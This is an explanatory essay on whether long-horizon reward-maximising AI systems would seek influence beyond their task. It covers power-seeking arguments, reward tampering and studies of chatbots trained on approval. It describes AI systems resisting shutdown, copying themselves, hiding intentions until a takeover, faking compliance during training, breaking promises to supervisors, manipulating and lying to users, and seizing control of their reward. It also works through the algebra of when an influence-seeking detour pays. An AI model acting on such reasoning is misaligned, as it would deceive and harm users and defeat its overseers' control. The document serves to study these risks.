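# Why long-horizon reward maximisers may seek influence beyond their task

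## Reward, planning horizon and why influence can pay

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system receives a score for the results of its actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Game-playing programs and robot controllers learn this way, and the language models that now write software and operate computers do so for part of their training. Since the 2000s, some researchers have worried that a capable system whose score is totalled over a long period may gain more by changing the world around its task than by doing the task. For example, a program that runs a warehouse can spend its time shipping orders, or it can first get control of the purchasing budget and then ship twice as many orders every day.

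If the second course brings the higher score, a system that aims to maximise its score has a reason to take it, and so to meddle with budgets, people and institutions that nobody asked it to manage. People disagree about whether real systems would act on such a reason. Much of the disagreement is about how far ahead the system plans and whether it aims to maximise its score at all, and both of these have fairly exact meanings.

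### How a system learns from reward

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent, the system that learns, and an environment, everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a single number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. For the warehouse program, an observation might be the list of waiting orders and the position of every robot. An action might send one robot to one shelf, and the designers might award a point for each order that leaves on time.

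Good choices often cost something first. A robot that goes off to recharge ships nothing for an hour, but a robot with a flat battery ships nothing for the rest of the day. The agent's objective is therefore total reward. Many tasks fall into episodes, bounded stretches of activity such as a game of chess or a working day. At the end of an episode the rewards add up to a total and the task starts afresh. Other tasks have no natural end, and a plain sum over endless steps may be infinite. Designers then apply a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay:

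total = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total (the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes).

The discount factor, γ, sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system counts the rewards that follow from its present action. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and counts only the next reward. A reward delayed by 50 steps keeps about 0.5 per cent of its value with γ = 0.9, about 60 per cent with γ = 0.99 and about 95 per cent with γ = 0.999. The discounted sum of an endless reward of 1 per step is 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of the horizon in steps, which comes to 10, 100 and 1,000 for these three values. The horizon in ordinary time also depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, it is a couple of minutes for an agent that acts once a second and about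 three months for one that acts once a day.

The same loop of observation, action and reward describes both narrow and general systems. A narrow system, such as a chess program, can solve one kind of problem, while a general system can solve problems across many domains.

### Training with reward and aiming at reward

Textbooks commonly say that the agent's goal is to maximise reward. This is a fair description of the training procedure's purpose, but it is only a hypothesis about the trained system, and *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it is usually false. On Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot drops rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting, grasping and carrying rubbish. The robot may later find out what the button does, but training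 has given it no urge to press the button, because no thought about the button ever preceded a reward. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness but did not produce organisms that pursue it.

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. The argument about influence depends on the system being something similar, a reward maximiser, which chooses actions because it expects them to bring the most total reward. A system trained with reward is not necessarily a reward maximiser.

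The essay addressed methods that adjust the policy directly after each attempt. Turner had not yet analysed language models that learn from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins. That case has since become the important one, because such a model already has concepts of reward, grading and tests, and reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning that uses them.

The two kinds of system are hard to tell apart because they behave identically as long as the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got round this by training two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other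 set swaps the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

The models were saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A model from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early model did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across the team's coding tests, the average trend was also upward, though its strength varied from test to test.

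This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will score well, but weaker evidence of a reward maximiser in the full sense. Højmark and colleagues measure how far behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, which does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which is scoring well in a way the designers did not want. A model can skip difficult software tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker can behave as its designers want.

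A model can also aim at reward without looking far ahead. In a transcript that OpenAI published in March 2026, a model under test reasons about how to "maximize final reward" and then adds, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." If the model meant it, its planning horizon was a single conversation, and acquiring influence to use next month would not have raised the grade it cared about.

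### Why outside influence can raise reward

For a system that does aim at reward, and over a long horizon, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The system's reward depends on more of the world than its task covers.
2. Some of the actions open to the system change that wider world in ways that raise its later reward.
3. The benefits of those actions come late, and the actions cost reward in the meantime.
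4. A system with a long planning horizon counts late benefits at close to full value.
5. A sufficiently capable reward maximiser finds such actions, and takes them when they bring more total reward than direct work does.
6. Such a system therefore seeks outside influence: effects on the world beyond its task, sought because they raise its reward.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. The warehouse program's score depends on customers placing orders, on electricity, and on the staff who maintain its computers and could rewrite its scoring or switch it off. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the system. A program that can only send commands to shelf-moving robots has almost no way to reach the purchasing budget, while one with an email account, passwords and permission to hire contractors has several.

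Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) write in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that a reinforcement learning agent by default has an incentive to gain arbitrary power and intervene in the provision of its own reward if it can make success probable, because this would yield the maximal reward. The agent they design has no such incentive because its episode must be over and its rewards settled before any of its plans could affect the outside world.

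*Intervening in the provision of reward* is an extreme form of influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent expecting to be able to tamper with its reward later would already have reasons to preserve itself and hide its intentions, because it would have to survive undetected until it had enough power to tamper safely. Much of the conduct that worries people would then come before any tampering.

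Premise 5 extends the argument from narrow systems to general ones. To gain control of a purchasing budget, a program that routes robots would need some understanding of accounts, contracts and managers, which routing does not require. If wider influence raises reward, so does the wider competence that it requires. In the 2020 conference version of their paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter start instead from the assigned task. They write that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner could count as an artificial general intelligence, as long as solving that task brings more reward than anything else the agent could do. That condition fails once the agent can take over and set its own reward.

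None of the premises depends on what the reward is for, so the conclusion would apply to a chess program as much as to a warehouse program. Instrumental convergence is the broader thesis that systems with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### A detour of 50 steps

A small example illustrates the comparison between influence and direct work in premises 3 to 5. Suppose the warehouse program receives a reward of 1 per step for direct work. It could instead use 50 steps to get control of the purchasing budget, receiving no reward during those steps and 2 per step afterwards.

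Take first a fixed horizon of H steps, at least 50, in which all reward counts equally. Direct work brings H. The detour brings 2 × (H − 50), since only the steps after the fiftieth pay. The detour wins when

2(H − 50) > H
2H − 100 > H
H > 100.

Over 80 steps the program would give up 80 points for 60. Over 200 steps it would give up 200 for 300.

Now let the work go on without end and apply a discount factor. Direct work brings 1/(1 − γ). The detour brings the same stream of reward, doubled and put off by 50 steps, which comes to 2γ⁵⁰/(1 − γ). The divisor 1 − γ is the same on both sides and cancels, so the detour wins when

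2γ⁵⁰ > 1
γ⁵⁰ > 0.5
γ > 0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986.

The detour doubles the reward per step, so it is worth taking if a reward delayed by 50 steps keeps more than half its value. At a discount factor of γ = 0.98, direct work earns a total discounted reward of 50 and the detour earns about 36. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the choice, because direct work then earns 100 and the detour about 121.

The detour has so far been certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability 0.6, and that failure ends all reward, say because the operators notice and switch the program off. The expected pay after the detour falls from 2 per step to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With a fixed horizon the detour now wins when

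1.2(H − 50) > H
0.2H > 60
H > 300,

and with discounting it wins when

1.2γ⁵⁰ > 1
γ > (1/1.2)^(1/50) ≈ 0.996.

At probability 0.4, the expected reward after the detour is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per step, which is less than direct work earns even without counting the delay. The detour is therefore worse at any horizon, because 0.8(H − 50) is never larger than H, and 0.8γ⁵⁰ is never larger than 1 for any γ up to 1.

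The same algebra covers any detour of this kind. If direct work yields a reward of 1 per step, and a detour lasts d steps and then yields g per step with probability p, the detour has the higher expected reward when pg is greater than 1 and the horizon is longer than pgd/(pg − 1) steps. If pg is 1 or less, direct work is better at any horizon.

### Horizon, gain and chance

Later disputes turn on three quantities in this example: the length of the horizon, the gain from influence and the chance of obtaining it.

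In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can influence the people who rate them. In one of their examples, a recommendation system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first push, so the system loses 100 points. Once converted, he awards it 100 points for each further push, so the system gains more than it loses over any horizon longer than two steps.

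Their theorem covers a simple class of cases, in which nothing happens by chance and one action changes the person permanently. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after influencing the person than it can without influence, by some margin, then every optimal policy includes the influence when the horizon is long enough. The riskless detour has the same structure, with an average of 1 without the detour and 2 after it.

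Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which a longer horizon prevents a form of influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead does not. Shortening the horizon removes influence that is rewarded only later, but may leave or even create influence that is rewarded quickly.

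The argument concerns how far ahead the trained system plans, which can differ from the period over which training gives reward. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a company that wants a model to pursue long-term profit and rewards it in the short term for actions that seem likely to achieve this. The model might learn to pursue the short-term reward. With good enough oversight, though, the highest-scoring policy could be one that actually pursues long-term profit, in which case short-term training would have produced a long-term planner.

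Such a mismatch might not show during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that has its own goal and can detect that it is in training. If it plans over a long horizon, it takes the rewarded action throughout training, which avoids modification and leaves it free to act on its own goal afterwards. A short-sighted policy with the same goal would act on it straight away, and training could then correct it.

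Seeking influence gains an agent less when direct work already earns nearly as much. If the warehouse program already earned 1.9 per step and the budget would raise that to 2, a 50-step detour that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile only over a horizon of more than 1,000 steps. The gain could be much larger if the agent controlled the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supposes that an agent could get so much more reward by tampering after a takeover that it might not pursue reward beforehand at all, except to avoid suspicion. A large gain can also make up for a low chance of success. At probability 0.4, a detour that leads to 2 per step is never worthwhile, but one that leads to 10 per step is worthwhile over horizons longer than 67 steps.

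The chance of success has drawn less attention than the horizon, though it alone can determine whether seeking influence pays. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also by Carlsmith, treats a takeover attempt as rational for an AI only if it has some realistic chance of success from the AI's own perspective, and assumes that this perspective is fairly accurate. In the example, a program that put its chances at 0.6 when they were really 0.4 would take a detour that loses reward on average, so bad judgement would not stop an AI from seeking influence.

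The result also depends on how much reward the program loses if the attempt fails. In the example, failure ended all reward. Suppose instead that the program loses only the 50 steps and then returns to direct work. At a success probability of 0.4, its expected reward after the detour is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 per step, so the detour yields more expected reward than direct work when the horizon is longer than 175 steps. At a probability of 0.1, the horizon must be longer than 550 steps.

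## The informal argument and whether narrow systems stay narrow, up to 2024

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, gave a famous earlier example of a detour like the warehouse program's, but on a far larger scale. He suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might seize the whole planet's resources and turn them into supercomputers to work on the problem. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig recorded his suggestion in the 2003 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In later versions of the argument, a machine with a harmless goal likewise finds a means to it that nobody had in mind.

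### Minsky's machine and the proof of 2026

Minsky's machine behaves as it does only if the proof is its only goal and it is willing to put off work on the proof for as long as the building takes. It must also have some way to get hold of other people's computers and believe that the ones it already has are not enough.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

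Most of Minsky's conditions were absent, since Claude was not a machine left alone to pursue one goal. According to a *Quanta Magazine* article that Torres summarises, Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with the model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that two quite different ideas were already present in a much simplified case, that he guided the work from there to the right analogous situation, and that Claude far outpaced him near the finish. A person set the direction for much of the way and could have changed it or stopped the work.

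The proof also did not require a planet of supercomputers. The timeline in Alpöge's statement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. As in the warehouse example, direct work was already going well, and diverting effort to the world's computer industry would have taken years and gained very little.

Minsky's story requires only that the machine believe its computers are inadequate, even if they are sufficient. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that, only days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the hypothesis in 2035. A machine as pessimistic as the forecasters could have made that mistake. The proof is therefore weak evidence against Minsky's argument. It shows that a system can solve a very hard problem without seizing anything, but nobody had built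 the single-minded machine he described.

### Omohundro's drives

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, extended the argument from one machine to nearly all capable ones. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he identifies several "drives", tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, applies these drives to a chess robot. He says that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

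Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The definition covers any goal and any design, whether a neural network or a theorem prover. He derives the drives from what such a system could do to help itself achieve its goal.

The robot could change its own software. An improvement in efficiency or learning speed would help in every future game, so it would be worth far more than any single win. A mistake that altered the robot's goals would be just as lasting. Omohundro concludes that such a system will try to improve itself, but will first study its own design and state its goals clearly so that later versions continue to serve them. He doubts that designers could prevent this by locking the system out of its code or giving it an aversion to changing itself, because it would look for a way around either barrier, perhaps by building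 a second program to run the forbidden computations.

The argument for a drive towards rationality rests on the expected utility theorem, a result in economics. Omohundro illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps paying for trips without ending up better off. According to the theorem, an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is. Markets and natural selection penalise only the weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, but a system able to inspect itself could look for all its weaknesses in advance. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that systems use the resources they acquire to become more rational, so less rational designs move towards rational ones.

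The robot would also have reason to preserve its goals. If it stopped caring about chess, it would win fewer games, so by its present standards a change of goal is nearly always a loss. Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have an unusual goal that refers to its own stored goals. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save space. Or it might gain from adopting a desire for revenge and letting its opponents see it, because the threat would deter them.

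A robot that values only chess has a reason to protect itself, because it can't play once it has been switched off. It therefore gives a very low score to any action that leads to its being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because these resources help with nearly every goal. Since it values only chess, it has no reason of its own to care whether others lose them.

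These arguments depend on the robot valuing a long future. Omohundro says an upgrade is valuable because it improves performance "forever". A robot that counted only the game in progress would have no reason to begin an upgrade that took longer than the game, and it would lose nothing from a shutdown planned for after the game. Omohundro does not state a long horizon as a condition, but his robot cares about all the games it will ever win.

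The robot also differs from a reward maximiser in that its goal is to win games. Omohundro contrasts it with a robot whose goal is to increase an internal counter of games won. That second robot could tamper with the counter and stop playing. A reward maximiser resembles it, and a separate literature covers the incentive of reward maximisers to control their reward.

A more basic objection is that a chess program cannot have any of these drives. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. A chess program searches over sequences of moves, so more computing power lets it look further ahead in the game but doesn't let it consider actions outside the game, such as breaking into a data centre.

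This objection is right about ordinary chess programs. Enough computing power alone would not turn one into Omohundro's robot because, in the terms of the six-step argument, no action open to the program changes the wider world. The objection does not apply to a system whose search space already includes the wider world. A language model that can write and run computer commands, for example, can send email and rent servers, whatever its current task. So the drives depend heavily on what a system can represent and do. Omohundro assumed that a system could act on the wider world when he started his definition from actions "in the world".

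### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, and a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Under this thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers from this that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values.

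The paper pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. For example, a superintelligence could have counting grains of sand as its only goal. Orthogonality makes it hard to predict which final goals an advanced system will have, but convergence is supposed to still make some of its behaviour predictable.

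Bostrom claims less than Omohundro did. In his talk, Omohundro made a claim about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", whereas Bostrom's thesis is only about what is likely for many agents. Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that willpower may or may not resist. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and nobody would call this a drive.

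Bostrom's qualifications vary between instrumental values. He derives self-preservation only for an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future", since other agents have no later work to survive for. Even then, the agent cares about its survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. A software agent that can copy itself may care little whether any particular copy survives.

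Preserving its final goals matters more to such an agent than preserving its body, though Bostrom lists exceptions here too. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust its promises, because others have preferences about what it wants, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. Like Omohundro, Bostrom notes that an agent might also discard part of its goals if storing it would take more resources than it is likely to be worth.

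The remaining values on the list are cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for a special case, an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and a program that routes warehouse robots is far from that position.

The first part of the thesis can hold in a case where the second does not, as in the warehouse example. Control of the purchasing budget is instrumentally valuable in the sense of the first part, but over 80 steps the program loses reward by pursuing it. Whether the pursuit is worthwhile depends on the reward given up, the chance of success and the horizon, which the thesis covers only with the word "likely". Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, which is plausible, but such an agent would also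 be better at recognising when the pursuit is not worthwhile.

### Tools, agents and services

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents, systems that choose actions and carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why anyone would need to build one. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) compared agents with tools. Both work out which action would maximise some quantity, but an agent then performs the action, while a tool presents it to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives.

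Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program is not trying to raise any quantity by getting the driver to obey, so tricking people would serve no purpose, even though one could fit a utility function to its outputs, as one can to any pattern of behaviour. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked this way and that far more intelligent software could too.

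Karnofsky denied the step of the six-step argument in which the system takes the most rewarding course of action. A tool might well discover that seizing the purchasing budget would double the warehouse's output, but it would show this plan to the manager instead of carrying it out, and the manager would presumably reject it.

A manager's review of a tool's plans protects only as far as the manager understands them. A driver can see where a route on a map goes, but a thousand-step plan for reorganising a supply chain is much harder to judge. A manager who approves such a plan on trust is carrying out what the tool chose, and if the tool ranks plans purely by output, that can include influence-seeking steps.

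Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made a different reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that tools would lose out to agents, not that they were secretly dangerous. He gave two reasons, the first of which is commercial. A person who has to read and approve each recommendation is slow and expensive, and in some work, such as high-frequency share trading, the opportunity is gone before anyone can read the recommendation, so firms that let the system act will outcompete firms that do not.

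The other reason is that a system that can choose which example to study next, which experiment to run or how long to think about a hard case will generally learn more from the same effort than one that only receives data. Gwern pointed to work that used reinforcement learning to design neural networks or to decide where in an image to look. On this view, the methods that make agents good at acting also make them better at thinking, so a pure tool would be less intelligent as well as slower.

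Gwern's reply disputes none of the steps in the argument, but rejects Karnofsky's assumption that people could stay with tools without giving up much. It gives good reasons to expect systems that act, but fewer to expect systems that plan for years. Its commercial argument has held up well, as companies now sell language models largely as agents that write software and operate computers. Its argument about learning supports a weaker conclusion than the reply's title suggests. Deciding where to look in an image is an action, but it affects nothing beyond the computation, and its benefit arrives almost at once. A system can make thousands of such decisions without having any way to influence the outside world or any plan longer than a few seconds.

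Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, built his case on that gap in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service, for example, may translate better than any human, but it needs no preferences about next year's texts. Drexler thought services could eventually cover every task that people want done, including developing new services.

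That last item is a reply to Omohundro's first drive, self-improvement. Omohundro argues that a system will improve itself because it will benefit from the improvement. Drexler instead describes AI research as a set of services, in which one system proposes a better design and others train and test it. None of them has to be the system that improves or have a preference about the outcome, so progress could be very fast without any single agent that has the goal of becoming more capable.

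Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against his instrumental convergence thesis. If almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, then a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends in ten minutes and requires a fixed amount of computing. Such a system would have little use for survival or resources. Drexler therefore rejected the assumption of a long planning horizon, which he thought a system of any ability could lack. He separately argued that training a system by reinforcement learning does not in itself make it an agent that seeks reward, several years before Turner's essay made that point widely known.

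A bounded goal does not necessarily limit the effort a system puts into it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. If it maximises the probability of having succeeded, it can always raise that probability a little by recounting the paperclips and building better instruments for counting them. Drexler's services avoid this problem because their time and resources are bounded as well as their goals. Training that penalises the use of time and resources also discourages anything unrelated to the task. For example, a translation service that used computation to plan for its own survival would be slower and more expensive to run than one that did not.

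Drexler's argument is harder to apply to work that does not divide into short tasks. Running a company for a decade, for example, requires comparing an investment now with its returns in year eight. If people make these comparisons and buy AI services to carry out the pieces, only the people are planning over the long term. If they also delegate the comparisons, the system as a whole plans over ten years, even if each service performs only a brief task. Drexler accepted that people could build such a system but thought they would have little need to. Gwern's commercial argument also applies here, because a company that waits for a human board to make its long-range decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them.

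By 2026 there was evidence for both of them. Most of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released that October came from a single prompt each, according to the *Quanta* article that Torres cites. A request that ends in a proof is close to what Drexler meant by a service, and the results were at or beyond the edge of human ability. But the models behind such results are general systems, which companies also offer as agents. Drexler had expected many specialised systems, but developers mostly built general ones and gave them bounded tasks.

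### How a narrow task can lead to general abilities

A system with a bounded task is therefore not necessarily narrow. It can acquire abilities well beyond its task in at least three ways, which discussions often conflate even though they require different conditions.

One route is through prediction, because a system whose reward depends on many things outside its task will predict that reward better if it models them. Suppose the warehouse program must decide in the morning how many robots to charge. The number of orders that day depends on the weather, school holidays and a competitor's prices, so a program that learned about these would do better than one that knew only about the shelves. It would still only move robots, since predicting these things better doesn't give it a reason to interfere with them. This route applies equally to myopic and far-sighted systems.

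Language models are the clearest example of a narrow objective producing broad abilities. They are first trained only to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a text. But people write about everything, and a model that predicts their writing well has to capture a good deal of grammar, arithmetic, geography and human motives. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable parameters, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training for any of these tasks.

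Reusing skills is another route to generality. A skill learned for one task, such as reading, planning or writing code, often helps with others, so a developer who wants fifty tasks done may find it cheaper to train one system than fifty. In 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks that included captioning images, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. That is a modest standard, and Gato was weaker than the best specialised systems on many tasks, but later language models made the economic advantage of training one general system clear. The pressure towards generality here comes from developers and their customers, and it doesn't require the system to want anything.

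The argument about influence requires the action route, in which the warehouse program learns about contracts to get the budget. Action needs all five premises of the six-step argument, while prediction needs only the first, that reward depends on more of the world than the task covers.

Where none of these routes is open, narrow systems have stayed narrow however strong they became. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and beat the best existing programs at all three. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so skills did not carry over from one to another. The reward depended only on the board, so predicting or changing anything else would not have increased it. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without learning to predict or influence the electricity supply, for example, because its simulated training world did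 not contain one.

By 2024, general systems had arrived mainly through prediction and reuse, whereas in the older stories a machine with a narrow goal becomes general as it seeks influence. Starting out general removes one obstacle to seeking influence. A routing program that had to learn accountancy before it could get at a warehouse's budget would need a very long time to do so, perhaps too long to be worthwhile. A language model assigned to the same warehouse would already have learned how budgets and managers work, so it could gain influence sooner, and a shorter horizon would be enough to justify the effort.

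### Systems that shape their users

For most commercial systems, the user is the closest part of the outside world. A recommender system is scored on clicks and a chatbot on ratings, and both can raise their later scores by changing the user. They can do this through their usual output, a recommended article or a reply, without an email account or a robot arm.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news site's choice of stories can alter who visits it and what they want to read. Many such systems learn by methods that assume their outputs have no effect on later inputs. This assumption is false, but it can be protective because training then doesn't reward the system for shaping its users. Krueger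 and colleagues asked whether changing the training method could make a system start responding to the incentive to shape its users.

They tested this with a game modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent in effect plays against its own future self. At each step it can cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the agent half a point immediately but gains it one point at the next step. Always cooperating is better in the long run, by half a point per step, and an agent with a discount factor above 0.5 should do it. The learners had a discount factor of 0, so they should always have defected. Cooperation is the warning sign here, since it means a supposedly myopic agent is acting to improve its own future circumstances.

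Learners trained by a simple method defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest. The outer loop compared learners on reward gathered over many steps, which favoured cooperators, and some populations of nominally myopic learners came to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. The reward for each cooperative step arrives during the next step, so a learner that happens to cooperate several times in a row receives high reward while cooperating and can credit it to the wrong step.

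The same thing happened in a simulated recommendation service, where the articles shown affected users' interests and which users came back. Recommenders with a strong outer loop predicted clicks more accurately, partly because they changed the users.

These were toy environments, so they provide little evidence of how far any real platform has changed its readers. They do show that the discount factor alone does not determine a system's planning horizon. Any process that selects among systems by their results over a longer period can extend the horizon to that period. A company runs such a process when it tests several versions of a recommender and keeps whichever earned most over three months, even if its engineers don't think of it that way.

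Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. Learners rotate through several copies of the environment, so each learner faces conditions created by another and gains nothing from its own influence. With swapping, the learners passed the test. For a recommender, this would mean moving groups of users between separately trained systems. A large platform could do this, but the method does not work when there is only one environment.

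Later work studied systems closer to real products. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots with simulated users' approval ratings as the only reward. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small open model that had already been through ordinary safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The settings included therapy-style conversation, booking assistance, political questions and advice about risky habits.

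In all of these settings the models reliably learned harmful ways to get approval. The booking assistant told users that a reservation had gone through when the system had returned an error. In the therapy setting, a model told a user recovering from addiction to take methamphetamine to get through a hard week at work. Most users would rate such advice badly, but the researchers had made some users susceptible to it.

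Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have found almost nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models turned to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

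This is strong evidence that rewarding approval can teach a capable model to influence the person who grants it, at least when that person is simulated. It is more limited evidence for the argument about long horizons. The approval came within the same conversation, so the models had no need to plan beyond it, and the results can be explained without assuming that the models were reward maximisers. Training would strengthen flattering and deceptive replies even in a system that had no concept of reward, as Turner's account of reinforcement learning predicts. The experiment shows that this kind of influence can arise with short horizons. It does not support the idea that seeking influence makes a system more general, because Llama had learned what it knew about addiction and loneliness from text before anyone rewarded it for approval.

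A mild version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

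## Agents that take control of their own reward, 2011 to 2024

A chatbot that flatters people raises its score by changing how they rate it, but a system that could write the score itself would not need their ratings. Omohundro's second chess robot, which values a counter of games won, could do this. From 2011, a small group of researchers worked out which kinds of agent would take control of their reward, and whether an agent that had done so would then leave people alone.

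### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imagined agent that can use a device to falsify everything it observes. The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, but it shows what an agent would do if it reasoned perfectly.

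In Ring and Orseau's set-up, observations from the outside world pass through a "delusion box" before they reach the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the box, which can replace the true observation with any other. The box starts out passing everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ mainly in what they try to maximise:

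- A reinforcement learning agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation.
- A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and scores more the sooner this happens.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- A knowledge-seeking agent scores by how many possible environments its observations have ruled out.

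Every agent except the knowledge-seeking one uses the box. The reinforcement learning agent sets it to report a reward of 1 at every step. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest series of observations that would count as success, and the prediction-seeking agent replaces surprising observations of the world with a predictable sequence. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the box, because it cannot learn about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

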